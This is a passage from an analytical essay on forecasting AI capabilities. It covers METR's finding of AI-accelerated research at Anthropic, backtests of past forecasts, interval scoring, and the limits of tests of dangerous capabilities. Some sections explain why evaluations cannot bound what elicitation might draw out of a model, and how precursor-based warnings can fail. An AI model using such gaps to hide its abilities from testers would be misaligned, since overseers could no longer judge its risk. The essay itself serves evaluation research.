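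METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, written for the Associated Press, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The acceleration therefore probably came from better algorithms and data, though this doesn't show that AI was responsible for them. METR also thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

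Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The published index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline, and was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. One explanation is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The faster trend is also clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out that with released models alone, someone could argue that there was a single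 jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

Anthropic's public account was more cautious than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in a confidential version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. A forecast that relied on the public report in August would therefore have been too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

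### Google's different finding

By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Both companies' results could be right. Google assessed the whole research process, while METR's public figure measures how fast benchmark scores rose. The two companies may also use AI differently. The figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what you would expect if Anthropic had sped up a lot and some of its competitors hardly at all.

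In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This doesn't quite contradict the October report. If the research has become harder, AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at the old rate. An interview is also weaker evidence than a technical assessment, so Google's case neither confirms nor refutes METR's result.

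### How much faster the researchers must be

If overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

Effective compute grows 12-fold a year at the illustrative rates, so doubling the pace means growing 144-fold (12 × 12). Training compute still grows only 4-fold, so efficiency has to improve 36-fold instead of the usual 3-fold, which is about 3.3 times its usual exponential rate. With somewhat different assumptions, Cotra gets a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

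Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old path, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast as before takes 4 to 9 times as much labour as before.

Finally, new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace. Cotra's estimate for the present is therefore about 10, though Cotra calls it very uncertain. It is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the agreement is only mild support because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up.

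The future case depends heavily on the formula. Under it, 100 times more labour makes algorithmic progress 10 times faster, even with no extra experiments. If experiments were a harder limit, so that researchers with unlimited help still had to wait for results, progress would stop speeding up at some point. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this is one of the points on which outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

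### Whether the speed-up will compound

The acceleration could level off or reinforce itself. If each tripling of efficiency takes twice as much research labour as the last, the next one comes sooner only when the resulting models more than double researchers' effective labour. If the models less than double it, each tripling takes longer and the pace falls back towards its old rate.

Here is how much difference this makes by January 2030, using the illustrative rates and treating a doubled pace as two years of old progress in one:

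| Pace compared with the old rate | Years of old progress in three years | Fall in reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 3 | 31% |
| 1.4 times as fast throughout | 4.2 | 41% |
| Twice as fast throughout | 6 | 53% |
| Twice as fast in 2027, four times in 2028, eight times in 2029 | 14 | 82% |

In the last row, effective compute grows by a factor of about 10^15. Nobody has tested a scaling law over anything like that range, so the 82% is little more than a sign that the method has broken down. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

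One year of faster progress at one company is weak evidence for compounding. METR also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The second and third rows have the most direct support, from METR's estimates for all developers and for Anthropic. The fourth is hard to rule out, because such a feedback loop would look much the same in its first year as a one-time doubling.

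Which row applies also depends on the actor. The board's team can use only models that companies have released, so the pace for released models matters most. A projection for a hostile state that steals an unreleased model would start from the faster internal trend.

Adding this feedback to a projection risks counting it twice. METR's latest time horizons come partly from models built during the speed-up, so the 3.6-month doubling time already includes whatever AI contributed to those models. A forecaster who starts from that figure should add only further acceleration. One who starts from the slower trend since 2019 has more reason to adjust for AI's help, because most of that record comes from before AI made much difference.

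## Checking the projections against past forecasts

The answer to the board's frontier question ranges from about one work-year to more than a hundred, depending on which trend a forecaster extends. Past forecasts of the same kind give some idea of how far to trust any of these answers.

### How a backtest works

A backtest shows how well a forecasting method would have done in the past. It has four steps:

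1. Choose a past date and set aside all data from after it.
2. Fit the method to the data that remains.
3. Forecast the later results, with a range around each forecast.
4. Compare the forecasts with what happened.

METR's chart of time horizons showed a doubling time of seven months in March 2025. Extending that trend for 21 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour gives three doublings, or 8 hours by November 2026. Faisal reports that the time horizon that month was about a working week, or 40 hours, which is about five times the projection.

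Horizons grow exponentially, so it makes more sense to score this error as a ratio, or as 2.3 doublings, than as 32 hours. For test scores in percentages, forecasters usually use the root-mean-square error. They square each miss, average the squares and take the square root, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

A single starting date gives only one test, so forecasters usually repeat the exercise from several dates, adding more data each time. The hard part is excluding recent data, because the person choosing the method still remembers it. Someone who designs a method in 2026 knows that reasoning training arrived in 2024, and may pick a curve that bends in that year. Forecasts published before the event avoid this problem, but it takes years to collect many of them.

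### Scoring the ranges

A forecaster who gives 80% ranges is claiming that about eight results in ten will fall inside them. The share that does is called coverage. If only six of ten ranges contain the result, the shortfall could be chance rather than overconfidence. When the ten questions are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer about 12% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. Ten forecasts are therefore enough to detect severe overconfidence, but not mild overconfidence.

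Coverage alone also rewards vagueness, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains the result. A better score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For an 80% range, the standard formula is:

score = width + 10 × distance between the result and the nearest end of the range

The distance is zero if the result is inside, and lower scores are better. If a benchmark result turns out to be 81%, three forecasters might score as follows:

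| 80% range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% to 85% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 84% to 90% | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| 20% to 100% | 80 | 0 | 80 |

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters score best on average by giving the range they really believe. Fithian used several such rules to compare methods of estimating time horizons, scoring each method on results left out of the fit.

The coverage calculation assumes that misses are independent, but in forecasts about AI they rarely are. If forecasts of the time horizons of ten models due next year all come from one trend line, and the trend speeds up, all ten will be too low. In the extreme case, where either all ten forecasts are right or all ten miss, a forecaster with well-calibrated 80% intervals has a 20% chance of missing every one. If the misses were independent, that chance would be about one in ten million.

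Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent tests a group of *n* forecasts is worth, if every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*:

independent tests = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to about 1.1, so ten forecasts about one trend provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

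### Six methods and 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the most systematic backtest of capability forecasts. It compares six ways of predicting the best score on a benchmark, each starting from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two methods predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either a summary of the model's results on many benchmarks, as in Ruan's observational scaling laws, or its Elo rating, a chess-style rating from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

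They sorted 38 models by date into four groups of roughly equal size, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the root-mean-square errors for the leading models, in percentage points:

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
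| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute whenever the method included an intermediate measure, perhaps because the date also reflects improvements in algorithms. Small differences in the table mean little, because few of the 38 models were leading ones and some test periods were as short as two months.

Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026, using release dates and Elo ratings because those were public for nearly all the leading models. They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple scaffold and for the best agents anyone would build:

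| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is the human expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified is the easiest to grade because the benchmark has a public leaderboard. The best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The six-point error after almost a year is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest, so the forecast did well.

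The forecast looks somewhat worse when judged on the progress it predicted. The best known scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 62.2%, so the forecast implied a gain of about 25 points, and the actual gain was 19. The overestimate is surprising because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their figures might be too low. Their method didn't account for reasoning models. They may have overestimated because they assumed a ceiling of 100%. If some of the problems are faulty or nearly impossible, scores would flatten out earlier than their curve did.

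To check the 54% forecast, someone would have to run the study's own scaffold, with its limit of 50 messages, on the models of January 2026. The RE-Bench forecast is a weak test whatever the result, because its 95% range for when agents would match human experts, August 2025 to May 2033, is so wide that it is very hard to miss.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated time horizons. At the start of 2025, there were good arguments that developers' heavy spending on reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt reviewed them that August in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). If progress had been that fast, the leading model would have had a time horizon of about 8 hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

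Progress in 2025 was still faster than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. But Greenblatt thought a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 might explain this, and expected a doubling time of about 170 days for about the next two years. Greenblatt also lowered the estimated probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

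The revised forecast then proved too slow. Doubling every 170 days from GPT-5's horizon would have given about 16 hours by November 2026, or 24 hours using the higher figure for GPT-5 from METR's newer tasks. The November measurement was about 40 hours.

Cotra had the opposite experience. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that were longer than 8 hours at least once each. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

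Here is how the forecasts compare with November's reading of about 40 hours:

| Forecast | Made in | Time horizon for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month doubling, extended | March 2025 | 8 hours |
| Greenblatt's 170-day doubling, extended | August 2025 | 16 to 24 hours |
| Cotra's first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours (15 to 40) |
| Cotra's revision | March 2026 | over 100 hours |

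Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and the revised forecast looks too high by a factor of at least 2.5. The forecasts were for the end of December. Another six weeks at November's doubling rate would bring the horizon to only about 50 hours, which is above the January range but half the revised figure.

A simple extension of the recent trend did better than either. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a reading from May 2026, projected week-long tasks by late 2026, but that was only a few months ahead. It also expects month-long tasks by mid-2027.

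Greenblatt and Cotra both seem to have reacted too strongly to the latest few months. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the outcome used to grade their forecasts is uncertain. METR has changed its tasks since January, and in March it corrected a mistake that had affected earlier measurements. If the new tasks have the same factor-of-2.3 uncertainty that ErnestScribbler found in the old ones, the true figure for November could be from 17 to 92 hours, and at the low end of that range Cotra's first median would have been too high.

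### Surveys and yearly predictions

Forecasters can also pool many people's judgments. For AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. Their combined forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, too high by about as much as Apollo's 87%. Overall, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the group was about right on benchmarks, too high on public attention to AI and too low on revenue. The leading companies earned about twice what the group expected.

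The State of AI Report, an annual review, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the report grades a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent for predictions that everyone else thought unlikely but poor for safe ones.

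Cotra attached probabilities to ten more predictions for 2026, two in each of five areas. In each area, she gave AI an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of managing a harder one. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

In August 2026, Cotra scored the forecasts in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed one, producing research good enough for a top mathematics journal, though perhaps not writing the paper. It was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

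With more than four months to go, that was close to what the probabilities implied for the whole year, and Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The score may overstate AI's abilities, because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI to do. The ten predictions also all depend on the general pace of progress, so they amount to far fewer than ten independent tests.

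A survey that repeats the same questions could show how experts' views change and whether they were right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that began in June 2025 and completed its first three rounds that year. The project also surveys superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% of a large forecasting tournament. Their record of staying accurate for several years comes from geopolitical questions, though, and none of their forecasts for the panel is more than 18 months old.

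### Dated scenarios

A scenario tells a single story with dates, so people can check it even though it gives no ranges. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, and it ends in superintelligence.

The group graded the scenario by comparing how fast each measured quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. In 2025, quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

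The 65% figure is an average over categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, but AI Futures Project preferred the first figure because seven of the 15 were about compute. The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model AI Futures Project intended, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph it published, which contained an error.

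The choice of outcome matters even more. Naam compared the scenario's time horizons with the OpenAI and Google figures for real work and found them 111 and 114 times too long, though the gap between test tasks and ordinary work explains part of the difference.

An independent check, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions by their status in April 2026. It counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if all 53 count but 87% if only the 31 with a clear status do, so the same scenario can look mediocre or excellent depending on how unclear cases are treated.

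The AI Futures Project also used its grade to adjust its later dates. If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both ranges assume that the scenario's pace will remain too fast by the same proportion as in its first year. The group had moved its forecasts later during 2025, but within a few months of this adjustment it moved them earlier again, citing METR's shorter doubling times. This is the third case of forecasters reversing themselves within about a year, though all three relied on the same chart.

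Of the scenarios here, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* has been graded over the longest period. It predicted artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. A 2026 scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, graded eight major predictions from the essay after two years. Three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were unresolved and two were too early to grade. The essay wrongly predicted that open models, whose weights are published, would fade. This error matters for security planning because the essay expected less danger from published weights than there turned out to be.

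### AI models as forecasters

If AI could forecast its own progress well, companies could update their projections every day at almost no cost. Backtesting this ability is difficult because a model may have learned the outcomes in training, and instructing it to ignore them doesn't remove that knowledge. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of work by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites a 52% gap in accuracy scores when models are only instructed to ignore what happened. Search tools can also leak answers through old web pages that have since been updated.

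*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test that limits agents to material published before each question's date. The test has 287 questions in nine fields, including technology and finance. Searching improved every model's forecasts, and the best agents did about as well as the market consensus.

Live tournaments are more convincing because nobody knows the answers yet. A team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best AI forecasters in all four quarterly comparisons on Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 20 points per question in the last one. Professionals still led individual AI forecasters in May 2026, but the AI forecasters were improving steadily. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives two trend lines that, if extended, would reach the level of top forecasters in about November 2026 or June 2027.

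Models seem to be much worse at predicting research. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on scientific advances made after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

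All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months on average. If the same bias affected a future case, the forecast would place dangerous abilities too late. Some of this bias probably comes from how the test was built. Wu and colleagues collected only advances that had happened by March 2026, so the set left out any that took longer than expected, which would make even a well-calibrated forecaster look late.

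None of these tests is mainly about AI progress. Wu and colleagues also tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the results on research may understate what AI forecasters can do now.

### How error grows with distance

Nearly everything graded so far was a forecast for two years ahead or less, and the board needs three. How much worse a three-year forecast will be depends on how the errors of different years relate. Take Cotra's January miss, a factor of about 1.7, as a typical error for one year:

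| Pattern of yearly errors | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, so that they partly cancel | 1.7 times | typically 2.4 times |
| The same error every year | 1.7 times | 4.6 times |
| An error that grows, doubling in the second year and tripling in the third | 1.7 times | 21 times |

An error twice as large here means the factor of 1.7 applied twice. The second row shows the error when the doubling time is constant but the forecaster gets it wrong, and the third shows the error when the doubling time keeps changing. The first row looks optimistic because METR's doubling times have shortened. Extending the seven-month trend already gave a forecast that was wrong by a factor of five after 21 months.

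Short tests also tend to miss rare events. Suppose a breakthrough as large as reasoning training occurs at random, once every three years on average. A two-month test period would have about a 5% chance of including one, while a three-year forecast period would have a 63% chance. A method could do well in dozens of short backtests without being tested on the kind of event most likely to make the board's forecast wrong.

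Few forecasts have been graded after three years or more. Apollo's forecasts date from February 2025, METR's first chart from March and *AI 2027* from April, so none can be graded at three years before 2028. The State of AI Report goes back to 2018, but each of its predictions covers only a year. Backtests can start earlier, but a three-year backtest that starts in 2023 has to rely on the few agents that existed then.

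Past forecasts provide even less evidence about old weights. Every forecast here was about the newest models, so none of them shows whether the 54 to 64 hours projected for the board's 2027 model is too high or too low. Even perfect forecasts of frontier benchmarks wouldn't settle this, because they predict published scores rather than the highest scores anyone could have obtained.

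## Why the future case itself cannot be tested

Anyone can grade a forecast of a published score once the score is out. The forecast that a team could take the board's 2027 model to between 54 and 64 hours by January 2030 is harder to grade, because no experiment directly measures the best case. The best case is the maximum over every method within the budget, including methods that nobody thinks of trying.

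### Before the date and on it

Nobody can run the test in January 2027, because the methods of 2030 don't exist yet. Giving a team $20 million instead of $1 million would only show the company what a larger effort gets out of the model with current methods. For the frontier question, the models don't exist yet either.

In January 2030 the methods exist and a team can spend the $1 million. If the team reaches 40 hours, that is a lower limit on the best case, since another team might have reached 90 hours with a scaffold the first one never considered. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI's abilities, makes the same point about present-day tests. If a paper doesn't describe the elicitation, its claim about a model's capabilities is only about one testing configuration.

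Most likely, though, nobody will spend $1 million on a three-year-old model, and then the question never resolves. Here is what each outcome would do to two opposite claims:

| What happens by January 2030 | "60 hours or more is possible" | "60 hours or more is impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| A team reaches 90 hours within the rules | proved | disproved |
| A team tries and reaches 40 hours | open, but less likely | open, but more likely |
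| Nobody spends the money | open | open |

No outcome in the table proves the second claim. The frontier case has a milder form of the same problem. Many companies compete to get the most out of the newest models, so the published record should be closer to the maximum.

Future cases are hard to score because later results can only show that a forecast was too low. A forecaster who always answered "10,000 hours" would probably never be contradicted. A board that judged its forecasters by how rarely later results exceeded their estimates would be rewarding exaggeration, and would end up buying security it didn't need.

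### What a failed attempt is worth

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. In one of their examples, the Project Zero scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, and to 100% when the model could make several attempts.

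"The Evals Gap" (Apollo Research, 2024) compares the problem to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests. Developers search for jailbreaks before release and presumably conclude that their model is hard to jailbreak, but users have jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of release.

Still, a failure is some evidence. Suppose the board thinks there is a 50% chance that the team could reach 100 hours, and that a competent team would have a 60% chance of finding a way if one exists. One failed attempt lowers the first probability to 29%, and three independent failures lower it to 6%, but no number of failures lowers it to zero.

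The weak point in this calculation is the 60%. The calculation needs a number for "how hard we tried", and Apollo Research concedes that evaluators have no principled way to quantify that. The three teams also probably wouldn't be independent. If they had all read the same papers and tried the same methods, three failures would be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

Barnett and Thiergart somewhat overstate their case for the day of the test, since careful fine-tuning can give a fairly good upper bound on what a system can do with the methods available that day. Their argument is much stronger for the years afterwards.

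### What can be tested instead

Although the board can't test the answer, it can test much of what went into it:

- The inputs. Another team can repeat the measurement of 16 hours. Forecasters can also check the price of computing and how much each year's new methods add to the old ones.
- The near-term implications. A forecast for 2030 implies something about 2028 and 2029, and the company could set aside $1 million a year to find out.
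- The method's record. In January 2027 a forecaster can take an open model published in January 2024, estimate from the data of that time what three years of new methods would add, and then pay a team to try.

That last experiment produces a result in months rather than years, though the result is only a lower limit and has the usual weaknesses of a backtest. Even so, the board would learn more about old weights from a dozen such trials than from any number of forecasts about new models.

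Near-term tests have a less obvious weakness. These are the four assumptions from the board's fixed-model projection, worked out year by year:

| Assumption | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | 32 hours | 64 hours | 128 hours |
| Half of each later gain overlaps with earlier methods | 32 hours | 45 hours | 64 hours |
| Each year's gain is half the one before | 32 hours | 45 hours | 54 hours |
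| Steady gains plus one tenfold advance in the third year | 32 hours | 64 hours | about 550 hours |

All four rows agree in 2028, so a test that year could show that the first year's gain was larger than assumed, but it couldn't help the board choose between them. In 2029 a result of 64 hours would count against the two middle rows, while a result of 45 hours might only mean that the team did a poor job. The difference between 128 and 550 hours appears only in the last year, when it is too late to decide whether to publish.

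People who do well on short-term questions may also be no better on long-term ones. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. Superforecasters had given AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 a probability of only 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across all the resolved questions, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100. The board's question looks only three years ahead, so short-term accuracy should be a better guide to it than to 2100. But the tournament is still a reason not to just adopt the view of 2030 held by last year's best forecaster.

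### The assumptions behind a warning

When no model has shown a dangerous ability yet, forecasters have no partial scores to extend. In their safety plans, developers therefore mostly test for a precursor capability, an easier ability they expect to appear first. As long as they don't find one, they treat a somewhat stronger model as safe to train.

Barnett and Thiergart think this rests on assumptions that nobody can justify at present. Forecasting inherits the three assumptions that tests of existing models already make, about threats, proxy tasks and elicitation, and adds more demanding ones about precursors. Taken apart, they come to seven. A guarantee that no dangerous ability will arrive unnoticed needs all of them, but the board's projection of a programming score needs far fewer:

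| Assumption | Does the board's projection need it? |
|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every serious threat | No, because the specification names the tasks |
| The proxy tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones | Only if the board applies the score to real work |
| Elicitation brought out what the model can do today | Partly, because an error moves the starting point |
| The dangerous ability has precursors | No, because models already succeed at some of the tasks |
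| Testers can measure the precursors | No, for the same reason |
| The precursors appear well before the dangerous ability | No, but an estimate of how much warning there will be does |
| Testers will notice them in time | No, because this is about the testers rather than the model |

A forecaster who doubts that testing drew out the model's full ability can widen the forecast's range, but a guarantee fails if any one of its assumptions is false. If the board asks instead about disabling company networks, and the model scores zero on that task, the projection also depends on the assumptions about precursors.

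### Three ways a precursor can behave

Barnett and Thiergart describe three possibilities. In the intended one, testers find the precursor early enough to put safeguards in place. In the second, the dangerous ability follows the precursor so quickly that it arrives before the next scheduled test. In the third, the dangerous ability appears without the expected precursor coming first, so there is no warning.

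Suppose the precursor is getting into one of the 50 copied company networks with hints, the dangerous ability is disabling ten of them without hints, and testers check the newest models every six months. Suppose also that frontier time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months:

- If the dangerous ability needs a horizon eight times as long, it comes three doublings later, or 10.8 months. Testers get between 4.8 and 10.8 months of warning.
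- If it needs a horizon only twice as long, it comes 3.6 months later. A six-monthly test has a 60% chance of falling in that gap.
- If one new training method produces both abilities at once, testers get no warning, however often they test.

Even the best of these is too short for defences that take years to build.

The board's published weights may give no warning either. Barnett and Thiergart note that a better elicitation method could suddenly improve the precursor and the dangerous ability together. Even if a warning came, only the defenders could act on it.

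*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines a precursory capability more strictly, as a "but for" skill without which the dangerous action is impossible. If the skill really is necessary, a model that lacks it can't take the dangerous action, but the only evidence that a model lacks it is a failed test. The definition also sets no minimum time between when the precursor appears and when the dangerous capability does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists whether precursors always precede and predict dangerous capabilities as an open question.

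The best experimental evidence comes from very small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting points. Each learned to continue a repeated sequence by finding where it had occurred before. In all 30, a component that copies information from the previous token formed before this skill did, typically 975 training steps earlier, about 15% of the run. The fall in training error was an equally good predictor of the order in which the networks would learn the skill, but it gave only about 50 steps of notice.

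Howe also trained networks that could not learn the skill, to see whether the precursor would raise false alarms. It raised none in the original artificial language. In a second language, where looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason, it raised a false alarm in all ten networks that could not learn the skill. Howe eliminated the false alarms by also requiring an early sign in the network's behaviour.

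The number of training steps between the precursor and the skill also changed with the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long. The ratio between the two arrival times was much steadier, and the skill appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the precursor.

Precursors can give usable warnings when researchers know the mechanism, can look inside the model during training and can build examples in which the ability never appears. None of these conditions is yet met for the ability to break into a company's network. If the gap between precursor and ability also shrinks in frontier models as training speeds up, a developer that speeds up its research will have fewer months of warning than it had with its last model.

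### A guarantee or a probability

In its essay, Apollo Research called for much more work on evaluations and argued that the field could close the gap between the tests it has and the tests it needs. In the discussion that followed, Lucas Teixeira, a research director at PIBBSS, asked what solving elicitation would mean. Teixeira thought nobody should aim for a test showing "once and for all" that a system lacks an ability and that no later technique could elicit it. Such a test would take something close to a complete science of AI.

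Teixeira instead expected better tests, a library of the best prompting and fine-tuning recipes, and more data on how fast such methods improve. Experts could then say that the chance of a catastrophe seemed acceptably low, having "vibed out" the probability, as Teixeira put it. Teixeira thought this was worth having but would not call it a solution.

The LessWrong page *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* reproduces a reply from a defender of the essay, who agreed that strict guarantees are out of reach but thought probabilities were achievable. Forecasters would predict a range of abilities, and the developer would treat the model differently if the upper end of the 95% range crossed a threshold that everyone had agreed on beforehand. The defender's example, which is nearly the same as the board's question, was what a motivated actor could get out of a model by spending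 $1 million on it in four years.

Suppose the board had agreed on a threshold of 500 hours, and its forecaster gave a 10% chance to the tenfold advance that leads to 550 hours. Although the most likely answer is around 60 hours, the upper end of the range would then be above the threshold, and the board would have to act even if nobody could show that the advance was coming.

The defender seems right that a decision needs only a probability, but it is hard to know whether the 10% is reliable. If the board's own question never resolves, the only check is whether the same forecaster's ranges are accurate on similar questions that do. Hardly any such record exists for old weights, so until someone builds one, it is fair to call the number "vibed out".

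Another participant in the discussion, who had recently done a trial at METR, thought the research would be useful whichever way it turned out. Researchers could fit scaling laws to the quality of elicitation as well as to compute. The laws would either hold and give an informal upper bound on risk, or fail and give developers a reason to be more cautious. The participant was optimistic that they would hold but stressed that nobody knows.

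### How thin the public record is

Little public data is available for testing these relationships. Costa examined 62 AI systems, using evidence up to 12 August 2026, and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. That is a very small sample for checking the assumption in the board's projection that the horizon doubles whenever compute triples.

The gaps also differ between open-weight and closed systems. All 35 open-weight systems in the audit have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a METR horizon but only eight have a compute estimate, and none of those eight was released in 2026. The public record is therefore least informative about the kind of model the board wants to publish.

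The results also depend heavily on one organisation. Costa counted 71 quantitative results as substantive, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. By a standard measure of concentration, the set is equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks are biased, most of the evidence shares that bias.

Comparisons over long periods are even harder when the test changes. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in scale between the old and new versions of METR's test would take about 31 systems measured on both, and the audit had seven.

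Costa chose the 62 systems for the purpose, so the percentages describe only this sample. Developers' private records may be much fuller. Costa wants each forecast to report which data are missing, how far its sources depend on each other and how the method did in a backtest fixed in advance, but doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. A team could fill the most relevant gap fairly cheaply by measuring the time horizons of a few dozen open-weight models whose compute is already known.

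### Breaks in the trend

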